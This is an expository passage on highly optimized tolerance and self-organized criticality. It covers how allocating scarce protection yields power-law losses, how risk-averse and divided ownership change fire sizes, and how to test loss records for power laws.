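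Most of the small forest's interesting properties then disappear. The regular grid works wherever the sparks fall, so the planner no longer needs to know the spark distribution and loses nothing when it changes. A stray tree joins only two tiny cells. All fires are the same size, so there is no heavy tail. An optimal layout for uneven sparks would still have cells of different sizes, but on a very large grid it would yield hardly more than the regular one. Manning and colleagues say that the model, taken literally, implies that good management could eliminate essentially all fires at minimal cost.

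Random forests do not have this problem, because the share of empty land at the critical density is the same at any grid size. Only design lets barriers take up so small a share of the land that they are no longer scarce.

Manning and colleagues reply that the problem is how the lattice model represents costs. In the model, a firebreak is only a gap in the trees, whereas real firebreaks, such as forest roads, cost money to cut and maintain. They add this cost explicitly, either as a fixed limit on total protection or as a price per unit. In both versions, protection stays scarce however large the forest is, and large losses return where sparks are rare. Their preliminary calculations suggest that the exponent depends little on which version is used.

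The correction is reasonable, and Carlson and Doyle had said from the start that the lattice was not a realistic model of any particular system. But scarcity, which followed from the size of the grid in the 32 by 32 forest, is an assumption in the corrected models. Anyone who applies HOT to a real system therefore has to show that protection there takes a lot of resources compared with the value of what it protects.

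## Why optimal allocation of scarce protection gives a power law

A planner with a fixed budget of protection can produce a heavy-tailed distribution of losses even in a model with no trees or grid. *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (Doyle and Carlson, 2000) sorts disturbances into categories and works out how the planner should divide the budget among them. This probability–loss–resource (PLR) model is the simplest mathematical form of HOT. A disturbance in category $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and causes a loss $l_i$, which shrinks as the planner increases $r_i$, the protection given to that category.

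### The allocation rule

The planner wants the smallest average loss that the budget $R$ allows:

$$\text{minimize } \sum_i p_i l_i \quad \text{with} \quad l_i = r_i^{-d} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i r_i = R$$

The number $d$ sets how well protection works. Doubling a category's protection halves its losses if $d = 1$ and quarters them if $d = 2$. In both cases returns diminish, so each further unit of protection saves less than the one before. (Doyle and Carlson's own formula subtracts a constant, so that full protection brings the loss to zero. This changes the small losses but hardly affects the large ones.)

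A little more protection for category $i$ lowers the average loss at the rate $d\,p_i / r_i^{1+d}$. If this rate is higher for one category than for another, the planner can gain by moving some protection to the first. The gains run out when every category has the same rate, $\lambda$:

$$\frac{d\,p_i}{r_i^{1+d}} = \lambda$$

This is the Lagrange condition for the problem. Solving it for $r_i$, and scaling the shares so that they use up the budget, gives

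$$r_i = R\,\frac{p_i^{1/(1+d)}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/(1+d)}}$$

Since $l_i = r_i^{-d}$, the losses are proportional to $p_i^{-d/(1+d)}$. Turned round, this is a power law:

$$p_i \propto l_i^{-(1+1/d)}$$

More common disturbances get more protection, but less than in proportion to their frequency. With $d = 1$, a category that is a hundred times rarer than another gets a tenth of the protection and causes losses ten times as large. This holds whatever the probabilities are. A larger budget divides every loss by the same factor, so the ratio of the worst loss to the average stays the same.

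### An example with three categories

Suppose that $d = 1$ and $R = 1$, so the loss in each category is one divided by that category's share of the budget. Suppose also that the three categories have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The best shares are then proportional to the square roots of these probabilities. The table compares the best shares with two simpler plans.

| Plan | Shares of the budget | Losses | Average loss | Average if the probabilities are reversed |
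|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Optimal shares | 0.70, 0.22, 0.07 | 1.42, 4.50, 13.5 | 1.82 | 12.6 |
| Shares proportional to probability | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 1.11, 11.1, 100 | 3 | 91 |

Compared with equal shares, the optimum lowers the average loss by about 40% and makes the worst loss four and a half times as large. The planner has not made a mistake. Starting from equal shares, a small amount of protection saves ninety times as much in the common category as in the rarest one, so a planner who cares only about the average will move it. (A risk-averse planner would settle somewhere between the first two rows.)

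If the probabilities are reversed after the planner has committed the budget, the average loss rises from 1.82 to 12.6, close to the worst loss in the plan. Doyle and Carlson note that, in general, an error in the probabilities can raise the average loss at most to about the size of the largest loss. That largest loss tends to grow as the planner tunes the design more finely.

Smaller errors do much less harm. If the rarest category actually has a probability of 0.10 instead of the assumed 0.01, and the most common has 0.81 instead of 0.90, the average loss is 2.9. Underestimating the rarest category tenfold therefore removes nearly all of the advantage over equal shares, but the average loss is not disastrous.

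The third plan has the same average loss as ignoring the probabilities altogether. *Replication Strategies in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Cohen and Shenker, 2002) proves this for any set of probabilities, in a study of how many copies of each file a file-sharing network should keep. Users look for a file by asking randomly chosen computers, so the average length of a search is inversely proportional to the number of copies. The best number of copies is proportional to the square root of how often users request the file, the same rule as in the example. Searches for unpopular files are still much longer than average, even though such a network has no cascades. The trade-off between common and rare events needs only a shared budget with diminishing returns. In the PLR model, cascades are only a reason to believe that losses depend on protection in the way the formula assumes.

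### Data compression

Doyle and Carlson built the PLR model by generalizing Claude Shannon's theory of data compression. A code replaces each symbol in a message with a string of binary digits, and the message is shorter if common symbols have short strings. The strings can't all be short, because no string may be the beginning of another, or a reader would not know where each symbol ended. Using 01, for example, rules out every longer string that starts with 01, which is a quarter of the possibilities. A string of $l$ digits uses up a share $2^{-l}$ of the possibilities, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1.

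This is a budget constraint, with $r_i = 2^{-l_i}$ and $R = 1$. The loss is now the length of the string, $l_i = -\log_2 r_i$. Making the marginal gains equal, as before, gives $r_i = p_i$, so a symbol with probability 1/1,000 gets about ten digits and a symbol with probability 1/1,000,000 gets about twenty. The losses have no heavy tail, because making a symbol a thousand times rarer adds only about ten digits. Doyle and Carlson treat this as the case $d = 0$.

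A heavy tail appears if long strings are disproportionately expensive. Somazzi, Ferragina and Garlaschelli (2023), in *On nonlinear compression costs*, consider codes in which the cost of handling a string grows exponentially with its length $l$, as $2^{tl}$ for some positive $t$. They suggest DNA coding, which needs costly equipment, as a possible case. In terms of the share $r = 2^{-l}$, the cost is $r^{-t}$. This is the loss in the PLR model with $d = t$, so the best shares are again proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+t)}$.

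L. L. Campbell published this result in 1965, and *Source Coding with Escort Distributions and Rényi Entropy Bounds* (Bercher, 2011) gives a short proof. In one of its examples, which has seven symbols, penalizing long strings more heavily shortens the longest string from six digits to four but lengthens the most common symbol's string from one digit to two. The allocation rule is 35 years older than the PLR model. Doyle and Carlson's contribution was to propose it as an explanation of large losses in forests, networks and other systems that people don't think of as codes.

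The comparison with coding also shows that optimization alone does not produce a power law. When $d = 0$, the same procedure gives code lengths that grow only logarithmically. The power law depends on the assumption that losses fall as a power of protection, which needs its own justification.

### What the dimension means

The justification is geometric. Manning and colleagues picture each category as a region where sparks are equally likely everywhere, so the planner should space the barriers evenly. On a line, doubling the number of cuts halves the length of the segments. On a square, going from ten cuts in each direction to twenty doubles the amount of barrier and shrinks each cell from about a hundredth of the area to about a four-hundredth. Losses therefore fall as $r^{-1}$ on a line and as $r^{-2}$ on a square. In general, they fall as $r^{-d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of what the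 barriers protect and the barriers have one dimension fewer.

The tail gets heavier as the dimension $d$ rises. With a higher $d$, a planner divides protection more equally between common and rare categories, since the shares are proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+d)}$. But losses also become more sensitive to differences in protection, and this second effect is larger. A category a hundred times rarer than another has losses 10 times as large when $d = 1$, about 22 times as large when $d = 2$ and about 32 times as large when $d = 3$.

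The dimension $d$ need not be physical. For websites, Doyle and Carlson take the loss to be the size of the file a user has to download, and the scarce resource to be links, since too many links make a site hard to navigate. Cutting one long document into a chain of linked files gives $d = 1$. If every file links to every other, the number of links grows as the square of the number of files, so doubling the links reduces file sizes by a factor of only $\sqrt{2}$, and $d = 1/2$. In these cases $d$ describes how losses respond to protection, and it has to be established separately for each system.

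### Two exponents from one rule

The PLR model is usually said to give a cumulative exponent of $\alpha = 1/d$, or 1/2 for a forest. Newman and colleagues calculated $1 + 1/d$, or 3/2 for a forest, from what is supposed to be the same theory. A tenfold increase in fire size makes fires of at least that size about three times rarer if $\alpha = 1/2$ and about thirty times rarer if $\alpha = 3/2$.

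Newman and colleagues used the continuum model, which has no categories. Every point of the forest has its own density of sparks, $p$, and its own patch size, $s$, and both vary smoothly from place to place. A patch of size $s$ needs a boundary proportional to $s^{(d-1)/d}$, so the amount of firebreak per unit of land is proportional to $s^{-1/d}$. If firebreaks have a cost $k$, the planner chooses $s$ at each point to minimize

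$$p\,s + k\,s^{-1/d}$$

The minimum is at $s \propto p^{-d/(1+d)}$, which is the PLR rule. The two models give the same optimal fire size where sparks have a given frequency, but they differ in how often fires of each size occur, which depends on how much land there is at each level of risk.

If the spark density falls off exponentially along a line, or as a Gaussian in two dimensions, each halving of the density covers the same amount of land. Land where the density lies between $p$ and $p/2$ therefore receives a share of the sparks proportional to $p$, and so does all the land with lower densities combined. The chance of a fire of size $s$ or more is then proportional to the spark density at which patches have size $s$. That density is proportional to $s^{-(1+1/d)}$, so $\alpha = 1 + 1/d$.

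To get $\alpha = 1/d$, we have to read $p_i$ as a density over losses, meaning the probability per unit of loss. Integrating this density over all losses above $l$ then lowers the exponent by one, from $1 + 1/d$ to $1/d$. But the optimization used $p_i$ as the probability of each category. The two readings agree only if the categories are close together and evenly spaced in loss, with as many between 1,000 and 1,010 as between 10 and 20.

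The three-category example does not meet this condition. Its losses of 1.42, 4.50 and 13.5 have cumulative probabilities of 1, 0.10 and 0.01. The probability falls tenfold each time the loss roughly triples, so $\alpha$ is about 2. That is the continuum model's value for $d = 1$, although the example is a PLR model.

Manning and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They warn that, with separate categories, the cumulative curve can be steeper than the curve of individual probabilities, shallower, or equally steep, depending on how the data sample the range of losses. *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (Moritz, Morais and colleagues, 2005) compares fire records with an α of 1/2, which likewise relies on a continuous approximation for large numbers of events.

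### The cuts model

Manning and colleagues connect the continuum model and PLR with a third model, the cuts model. In it, a planner divides a line into blocks with a limited number of infinitely thin cuts. The density of sparks varies continuously along the line, as in the continuum model, but the losses take discrete values, as in PLR.

Their solution counts each block's length against the probability of a spark in that block or any later one. (On a website, this would describe users who have to download the earlier files to reach the later ones.) They show that it has the same limits as the ordinary average loss. If the sparks are exponential, and the unit of length is the distance over which their density falls by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, the length of each block determines the next:

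$$l_{i+1} = e^{l_i} - 1$$

When cuts are dense, neighbouring blocks have almost the same length, so the losses are nearly continuous and $\alpha = 2$, as in the continuum model. As cuts become sparser, each block becomes far longer than the one before, and $\alpha$ approaches 1, the value usually given for PLR. Manning and colleagues suggest that real records mostly fall in the sparse regime because people rarely monitor small fires, outages or downloads.

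With exponential sparks, though, the model gets there very slowly. One can start with a block of length 1, apply the rule repeatedly, and calculate the exponent between each block and the next.

| Block length | Next block length | $\alpha$ between the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.85 |
| 1.7 | 4.6 | 1.75 |
| 4.6 | 96 | 1.50 |
| 96 | about $5 \times 10^{41}$ | 1.05 |

If the block of length 1 comes first, the chance that a spark lands in the last block is about one in $10^{45}$. No real system of this kind would show an exponent close to 1.

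The sparse regime is easier to reach when the distribution of sparks is itself heavy-tailed. If the density of sparks falls as $x^{-(a+1)}$ with distance $x$, Manning and colleagues find that the exponent for small losses is $2a/(a+1)$. For $a = 2$ it is 4/3, which is closer to 1, and in the limit as $a$ approaches 1 it is 1 for losses of every size. The PLR model also needs heavy-tailed disturbances. With $d = 1$, evenly spaced losses require the probability of the $i$th category to fall as $1/i^2$, so the disturbances must follow a power law before the planner allocates any protection. This removes one of the attractions of HOT, that the power law did not have to come from the sparks.

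Pooled data is the other possible source of evenly spaced losses. Doyle and Carlson's web records cover 591 users, and their main fire record covers all the land managed by the US Fish and Wildlife Service. Manning and colleagues suggest that such mixtures might fill the gaps between one system's categories, but leave the general analysis to later work.

Pooling fills the gaps but need not change the slope. Suppose many planners use the three-category design with slightly different budgets. The pooled chance of exceeding a given loss is the average of the separate chances. Each of those falls with an exponent of about 2, so the average does too. The exponent would drop to 1 only if the systems differed in a particular way that put more probability on large losses, and nothing in the PLR model implies that they would.

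### Whether the exponent is a prediction

Among these exponents, Manning and colleagues prefer the PLR value, partly because it fits records of web traffic, fires and power outages better. They also know of no clear case in which the continuum value applies. Their argument about unrecorded small events is independent of the fit to data, but it supports the PLR value only if the large events lie far enough into the sparse regime.

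The dimension $d$ is also adjustable. Doyle and Carlson use $d = 2$ for forest fires, but they report that California brush fires match the model equally well with $d = 1$, which they attribute to unusually rugged terrain that breaks up the landscape. They may be right, but they give no separate measurement of the terrain from which to predict 1 rather than, say, 1.5.

HOT can fit exponents of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 with a dimension of 1 or 2 and either way of counting, and heavy-tailed sparks can give values in between. An observed exponent in this range is therefore weak evidence for the theory. An exponent of 0.15, as in early simulations of the self-organized forest, would be harder to explain because the PLR formula would require a dimension between six and seven.

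The direction in which the exponent changes with dimension is a better test because it does not depend on the way of counting. Both HOT formulas give steeper power laws in lower dimensions. The standard SOC models show the opposite trend, and their forest-fire exponent rises from less than 0.2 in two dimensions to about 1/2 in more than six. Doyle and Carlson point out that brush fires have a steeper distribution than forest fires, and that later web traffic, from more densely linked sites, has a steeper distribution than 1995 traffic. Both comparisons favour HOT, provided that the effective dimension was lower in the steeper cases.

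One could test the allocation rule without assuming anything about sampling. If a planner has minimized the average loss, $p_i\,l_i^{1+1/d}$ must be the same for every category. In the example, where $d = 1$, $p_i l_i^2$ is 1.82 for all three categories. Checking this in a real system would require defining the categories in advance, recording how often each kind of disturbance occurs and how much it destroys, and separately measuring how losses respond to protection. Doyle and Carlson's web and fire records list event sizes but not the protection behind each event.

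## Risk-averse designers and many separate designers

In the HOT forest and the PLR model, a single planner minimizes the average loss. But some planners care more about avoiding ruin than about the average, and many systems have no single planner. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, count more than 3,200 separately owned electrical grids in the United States. Cautious planners and separate owners still optimize, but the large losses in their systems differ from those under a single planner who minimizes the average.

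### A planner who fears large fires

Newman and colleagues call their risk-averse version of HOT "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD. If a fire burns a share $s$ of the forest, the planner values the outcome at

$$u(s) = \frac{(1-s)^a}{a}$$

and maximizes the average of $u$. At $a = 1$ this is the same as maximizing yield. Below 1 the curve is concave, so each further tree lost counts for more than the one before, and if $a$ is negative, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad.

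With $a = -5$, one more burnt tree in a fire that has already taken half the forest counts 64 times as much as in a very small fire. In a fire that has taken a tenth of the forest, it counts less than twice as much. The planner therefore divides the largest patches further and treats the small ones much as before. In the continuum model, the best patch size $s$ at a point with spark density $p$ now satisfies

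$$p \propto s^{-(1+1/d)}\,(1-s)^{1-a}$$

The first factor is the risk-neutral rule. The second is close to 1 for small patches and falls to zero as a patch approaches the size of the whole forest. The table shows the second factor's effect on fires in two dimensions with Gaussian sparks. It gives the frequency of fires near each size as a percentage of the risk-neutral power law, with the curves matched at the smallest fires.

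| Share of forest burned | $a = -1$ | $a = -3$ | $a = -5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 85% | 77% |
| 20% | 85% | 68% | 52% |
| 50% | 58% | 23% | 8% |
| 90% | 13% | 0.25% | 0.004% |

The cutoff depends on the choice of utility function. A planner who minimizes the average square of the fire size is also risk-averse, since a fire twice as large counts four times as much. For this planner, the same calculation gives a steeper power law, with $\alpha = 2 + 1/d$ instead of $1 + 1/d$, and no cutoff below the size of the forest. Manning and colleagues make the general point that other cost functions give power laws in the cost of events, though not necessarily in their size. So Newman and colleagues go a little too far when they say that a power law requires indifference to risk. Their own utility function cuts off the tail because it penalizes a fire according to how little forest is left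 standing.

Even then, the planner's losses still have a heavy tail when measured by $u$ instead of in trees. Newman and colleagues find that these losses follow a power law that does not depend on the dimension. Its cumulative exponent is $1 - 1/a$, which is 1.2 at $a = -5$.

### The price of caution

In simulations by Newman and colleagues on a 128 by 128 grid, risk aversion lowers the yield only slightly, from 0.904 for a risk-neutral planner to 0.900 at $a = -3$ and 0.888 at $a = -5$. Even the most cautious of these planners loses less than 2% of the yield. They warn that the loss could be larger in other models, including PLR. The lattice is a favourable case because its firebreaks reduce the yield very little.

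The three-category PLR example with scarcer protection gives a rough idea of the difference. If the planner minimizes the average squared loss, the best budget shares change from 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07 to 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. The worst loss falls from 13.5 to 7.6, while the average rises by about 6%, from 1.82 to 1.92. That still seems worthwhile for anyone who could not survive a loss of 13.5.

Newman and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that COLD designs also cope better with flaws and unexpected sparks. The largest patches in these designs are smaller, so a gap in a firebreak joins smaller patches, and a spark in an unlikely place burns less. In the three-category example, the conjecture holds for unexpected sparks. When the probabilities are reversed, the cautious planner loses 7.1 on average, while the risk-neutral planner loses 12.6. The conjecture is less obvious for flaws, because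 a planner who divides the large patches builds more firebreaks, and each can have a gap.

Forest planners use both risk-neutral and risk-averse objectives. *Advancing Forest Fire Prevention* (2024) places firebreaks on at most 5% of a landscape to minimize the expected number of cells burned, a risk-neutral goal. *Integrating Wildfire Risk into Robust Forest Management Optimization* (2026) looks for mixes of management methods that perform well across scenarios with both expected and worst-case fire damage.

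Carreras, Newman (a different Newman) and colleagues (2009), in *The impact of risk-averse operation on the likelihood of extreme events*, studied a model of infrastructure in which demand grows every day and engineers upgrade components after failures. Risk-averse operators had fewer failures, but extreme events became more probable. These operators control how fast they upgrade and replace components while the load keeps rising, so their caution affects the future state of the system as well as the next failure. The COLD planner, by contrast, lays out a forest once, for fixed conditions, and gives extra weight to the largest fires.

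### A forest with many owners

In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and three colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories keep the risk-neutral objective but divide the forest among separate owners. They split a 128 by 128 grid into equal square plots, one per owner, and vary the number of owners from one, which gives the HOT model, to 16,384, or one per grid cell. Each owner decides where to plant trees on their plot. The owner's payoff is the number of trees that survive minus a fixed cost per tree planted. Lightning strikes most often near one corner of the grid. The simulation starts with bare land, and the owners repeatedly revise their plots in response to one another. This approximates a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no owner can gain by changing only their own plot.

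When a new tree joins two blocks, a single planner counts all the extra losses, but an owner counts only those on their own plot. Economists call the losses on other plots an externality.

This can matter a great deal in a one-dimensional forest. Suppose that lightning is equally likely anywhere on a line of 10,000 squares and that planting a tree costs half of what a surviving tree is worth. The formulas that Vorobeychik and colleagues derive imply that a single planner leaves a gap after about every 70 trees. If every square has its own owner, each owner plants as long as the tree has at least an even chance of surviving, and the equilibrium blocks contain between about 2,500 and 5,000 trees. The owners together earn about half of what the planner would if the blocks contain 2,500 trees. They earn nothing if the blocks contain 5,000, because a fire then destroys half the forest and the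 surviving trees are worth only as much as the whole forest cost to plant.

In two dimensions, the density of trees fell as the number of owners rose to 1,024, although this reasoning suggests that more owners should mean more trees and fewer firebreaks. The density generally exceeded the single planner's only at 4,096 owners or more. The single planner leaves most of the forest undivided, but an owner far from the lightning can't rely on the neighbours to stop a fire, so they clear land along their own boundary. Neighbours often ended up sharing these firebreaks without agreeing to.

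The dip ends when plots become too small to protect. A firebreak of one empty row and one empty column takes up 6% of a 32 by 32 plot, 44% of a 4 by 4 plot and 75% of a 2 by 2 plot. With 4,096 owners on 2 by 2 plots, only those close to the lightning still found a firebreak worthwhile. With one owner per square and no planting cost, all the owners plant, except possibly one, and a single spark burns essentially everything. Separate owners can therefore protect too much or too little. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (2015) reports that both errors can also occur in network models and credits the finding to Acemoglu and colleagues.

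The positions of the firebreaks also became less related to where lightning strikes. Vorobeychik and colleagues divided the share of lightning that hits empty squares by the share of squares that are empty. A ratio of 1 means that the firebreaks are hit no more often than if they were placed at random. The ratio was high for a single planner and fell towards 1 as the number of owners grew. With only 16 owners, the firebreaks were already spread almost evenly.

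This made the forest less fragile when lightning struck in unexpected places. When Vorobeychik and colleagues moved the centre of the lightning distribution to random places, forests with between 16 and 1,024 selfish owners lost less than the single planner's forest did. With up to about 256 owners, total welfare under the original lightning distribution also stayed fairly close to the optimum.

That result is probably due partly to how few squares firebreaks take up on a grid of this size. If 16 owners each clear one row and one column, the firebreaks form a regular grid 32 squares apart, and the yield is about 0.88 wherever lightning strikes. Newman and colleagues' planner, who knew the spark distribution, reached only 0.904 on a grid of the same size. If protection required clearing more squares, duplicating it on every boundary would waste more.

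### The largest fires under divided ownership

The tail of the fire-size distribution grew heavier with more owners in every setting that Vorobeychik and colleagues tried. The 90th percentile of fire size rose steadily with the number of owners. Higher planting costs and more widely spread lightning made large fires rarer, because both led owners to leave more land empty. With few owners, the distribution was close to a power law over part of its range, but with many it curved visibly away from one even at intermediate sizes.

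A simpler game shows why separate owners tolerate such large cascades. In DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman (2023), in *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs*, each of $n$ nodes in a network either pays $C$ for protection or risks an infection that costs it $L$. The infection starts at a random node and spreads through all the unprotected nodes it can reach. A node in an unprotected region of $k$ nodes becomes infected with probability $k/n$, so it is worth paying for protection only if

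$$k > \frac{C}{L}\,n$$

If protection costs a tenth as much as infection, no separate owner has a reason to break up a region until it contains a tenth of the network, however large the network is. On a square grid of $n$ nodes, a central planner can keep regions down to about $n^{2/3}$ nodes, a share of the network that shrinks as $n$ grows. With a million nodes, the planner's regions would contain roughly 10,000 nodes, while the separate owners' regions could contain up to 100,000. DiCicco and colleagues report that on such grids the worst equilibrium can cost more than the optimum by a factor that grows as $n^{1/3}$.

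Separate owners do much better if they lose something when others fail. *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* (Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich, 2025) models selfish agents who buy links and protection, where each agent benefits from every other agent it can still reach after an attack. If $n$ agents settle on a network with at least one link and one protected agent, total welfare is $n^2$ minus an amount at most proportional to $n$, about the same as with no attacker. This holds for random attacks, for attackers who try to destroy as many nodes as possible and for attackers who try to minimize welfare, but a specially tailored attacker can still reduce welfare to the level of a network with no links. Total welfare is also an average measure, so a high value does not rule out rare large losses.

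Ownership affects design choices even in a critical system. Brummitt and colleagues simulated sandpile cascades on two linked networks of 2,000 nodes each. Compared with almost no links, linking about 7.5% of the nodes to the other network cut the chance of a cascade through more than half of one network by about 70%, because the neighbour absorbed some of the load. Further links raised the chance again. An owner who cares only about large cascades at home would therefore stop at about 7.5%. But the new links also let the combined system hold more load, and its largest cascades grew slightly. When they moved existing links instead of adding new ones, this growth mostly disappeared.

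Owners of networks with unequal capacity would disagree about how many links should join them. In one simulation, the network with less capacity did best when about 5% of its nodes had links to the other, and the network with more capacity did best at about 30%. Brummitt and colleagues suggest that this could lead to an arms race, in which each owner adds capacity to protect against cascades from the other.

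### Telling a divided forest from a critical one

An investigator could mistake a forest divided among many planners for a self-organized critical one, even though every empty square results from someone's optimization. As in SOC, its firebreaks have little to do with where lightning strikes, and its fire sizes have a heavier tail than they would under a single planner. The clearest remaining difference is the curved distribution of fire sizes, which Vorobeychik and colleagues consider entirely unlike criticality. A tail that breaks off at large sizes is also ambiguous, because either a cautious planner or a cascade with a branching ratio slightly below 1 can produce it. The investigator therefore needs to find out who controlled the barriers and which losses they had to bear.

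The number of owners also affects whether fines help. Vorobeychik and colleagues tried fining owners for each tree, to discourage planting that endangers others. With one owner per square, a small fine raised total welfare considerably, and larger fines added little. With between 4 and 64 owners, fines did not raise welfare and sometimes lowered it, presumably because those owners were already leaving too much land empty.

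## What loss data can and cannot tell about the cause

SOC and HOT differ on much more than the sizes of losses, but most of their differences concern things that a list of past losses leaves out, such as whether there were any barriers and who placed them.

| | SOC | HOT |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the heavy tail | Disturbances can just spread across the whole system | Protection is thin where disturbances are rare |
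| Density | Near the critical point | Usually well above it |
| Spatial structure | Irregular clusters, statistically alike everywhere | Compact cells, smaller where sparks are common |
| Sparks move to new places | Same distribution of losses | Large losses become much more common |
| A small flaw | Same distribution of losses | Can join two cells and multiply the average loss |
| Exponent $\alpha$ | Rises with dimension, from below 0.2 to 1/2 in forest-fire models | Falls with dimension, as $1/d$ or $1 + 1/d$ |
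| Remedy | Change the growth, the rate of disturbances or the way they spread | Inspect barriers, study rare disturbances, accept a lower yield |

Most of these contrasts come from Carlson and Doyle. An investigator can estimate only the power-law exponent from loss sizes alone, and even that is harder than it seems.

### Testing for a power law

The traditional method is to plot the share of losses above each size on logarithmic axes. A power law gives a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, but other distributions give nearly straight lines. The main alternative is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal distribution. Its slope steepens as losses grow, but only slowly if the logarithm has a large standard deviation. Marković and Gros plot a lognormal for which this standard deviation is 10. The $\alpha$ implied by the slope of its density rises only from 1.00 to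 1.07 as losses grow a thousandfold, which is too small a change to detect in any ordinary set of records.

Fitting a straight line also gives poor estimates of the exponent when the data do follow a power law. Newman generated a million random numbers from a power law with $\alpha = 1.5$ and fitted a line to their histogram by least squares. The fit gave 1.26, with a stated error of only 0.02.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a better procedure. It starts with maximum likelihood, which selects the exponent that makes the observed losses most probable. For $n$ losses of at least $l_{\min}$, the estimate is

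$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln (l_i / l_{\min})}$$

The estimate $\hat{\alpha}$ is one divided by the average natural logarithm of the losses, after dividing each loss by the smallest, $l_{\min}$. For losses of 10, 20, 40 and 80, $l_{\min}$ is 10 and the average is 1.04, so $\hat{\alpha}$ is 0.96. The standard error is about $\hat{\alpha}/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of losses, which gives 0.48 here.

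The formula needs a value for $l_{\min}$. If it is too low, the fit includes losses that do not follow the power law, and if it is too high, the fit discards usable data. Clauset and colleagues try each possible value, fit the exponent to the losses above it, and measure the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted cumulative curves. They keep the $l_{\min}$ that makes this gap, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, smallest.

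One can fit a power law to any data, so the next step is to check whether the fit is plausible. Clauset and colleagues generate a thousand or more artificial data sets from the fitted power law, refit each one and measure its distance from its own fit. The $p$-value is the share of artificial sets with a larger distance than the real data. They reject the power law if $p$ is 0.1 or less.

Even if a power law passes, another distribution may fit the data as well or better, so the last step compares how probable the data are under the power law and under each alternative. The alternatives include the lognormal, the exponential, a power law with an exponential cutoff at large sizes, and the stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but faster than a power law. A further test shows whether the difference is too large to be chance.

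Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen passed the plausibility check. But the comparison with alternatives convincingly supported a power law for only one data set, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. It also ruled out the lognormal for only one, the sizes of web downloads, which had already failed the plausibility check. Their results for four records of losses are typical.

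| Record | Events | Events above $l_{\min}$ | $\alpha$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US blackouts, 1984–2002 | 211 | 59 | 1.3 ± 0.3 | Power law plausible, but so are the lognormal and even the exponential |
| Fires on US federal land, 1986–1996 | 203,785 | 521 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | Power law rejected, and a version with a cutoff fits better |
| Wars, 1816–1980 | 115 | 70 | 0.7 ± 0.2 | Power law and lognormal both plausible |
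| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2006 | 9,101 | 547 | 1.4 ± 0.2 | Power law and lognormal both plausible |

The counts in the third column explain much of the uncertainty. Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 events above $l_{\min}$ to estimate $l_{\min}$ well in tests on artificial data, though they had deliberately made those data difficult. The fire record has more than 200,000 entries, but only about 500 of them, a quarter of 1%, are above $l_{\min}$. That count is uncertain by several thousand, because a slightly lower $l_{\min}$ would include many more fires.

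Passing the plausibility check is weak evidence for a power law when there are so few events. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a lognormal, keeping only values of 15 or more, and on average the power law passed. A power law with $\alpha = 1.35$ and this lognormal both give about a 1 in 500 chance of exceeding 1,500. But the chance of exceeding 150,000 is about 1 in 250,000 under the power law and 1 in 36 million under the lognormal.

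Anyone who sets aside money for disasters has to choose between such extrapolations. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), a paper on cyber insurance, compares the power law, the lognormal and a power law with a cutoff, and ranks the lognormal as the fastest to decay. That ranking may hold over a limited range, but a power law with an exponential cutoff always decays faster than a lognormal once losses are large enough.

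### How the fitted range changes the answer

Estimates also depend on how much of the record an analyst includes. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) collects published exponents for many phenomena. For forest fires, $\alpha$ runs from 0.53, fitted over four powers of ten, to 1.20, fitted over half a power of ten, and for blackouts it runs from 0.35 to 1.30. The average loss is infinite at the low end of each range and finite at the high end, and the stated errors are far too small to explain the differences.

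An automatic rule for choosing $l_{\min}$ removes the analyst's discretion but can still leave the estimate biased. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (Wang, 2026) studies a version of Clauset and colleagues' rule on two standard network models, where the quantity of interest is each node's number of connections. The distribution of these numbers approaches a power law only gradually, so lowering $l_{\min}$ increases bias, though it reduces random error. Wang proves that the rule chooses a value at which the two are of similar size. The usual standard error accounts only for the random error, so the interval around the estimate is shifted by the bias.

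Wang then applied the rule to 3,440 lists of connections from real networks. Many nodes have exactly the threshold number of connections, and this version of the rule may keep any fraction of them. In 9.9% of the lists, changing that fraction moved $\alpha$ across 2, the boundary between finite and infinite variance. Loss records could have the same problems, since people round acreages and customer counts, and few losses follow an exact power law from a definite starting point.

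### One exponent, several causes

Even a perfect estimate of $\alpha$ would not identify the cause, because the critical branching process and the two-dimensional PLR model, on its usual reading, both have $\alpha = 1/2$. They share this exponent even though the branching process has no barriers and a planner carefully places every barrier in the PLR model.

The coin-tossing game behind the branching process also gives this exponent without any cascade. If a group of related species gains and loses members at random until none remain, its lifetime follows a power law with $\alpha = 1/2$. Newman reports $\alpha = 0.7 \pm 0.3$ for the lifetimes of fossil genera, though he considers the evidence for a power law tenuous.

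SOC does not have a characteristic exponent either. When Marković and Gros compared two-dimensional sandpiles of different sizes, they found an $\alpha$ of about 0.15 for small avalanches and about 0.31 for large ones. They recommend comparing whole curves, including how the largest events change with system size, because different kinds of critical system often have similar exponents but clearly different curves. This comparison requires records from several similar systems of different sizes, and such records are rare outside simulations.

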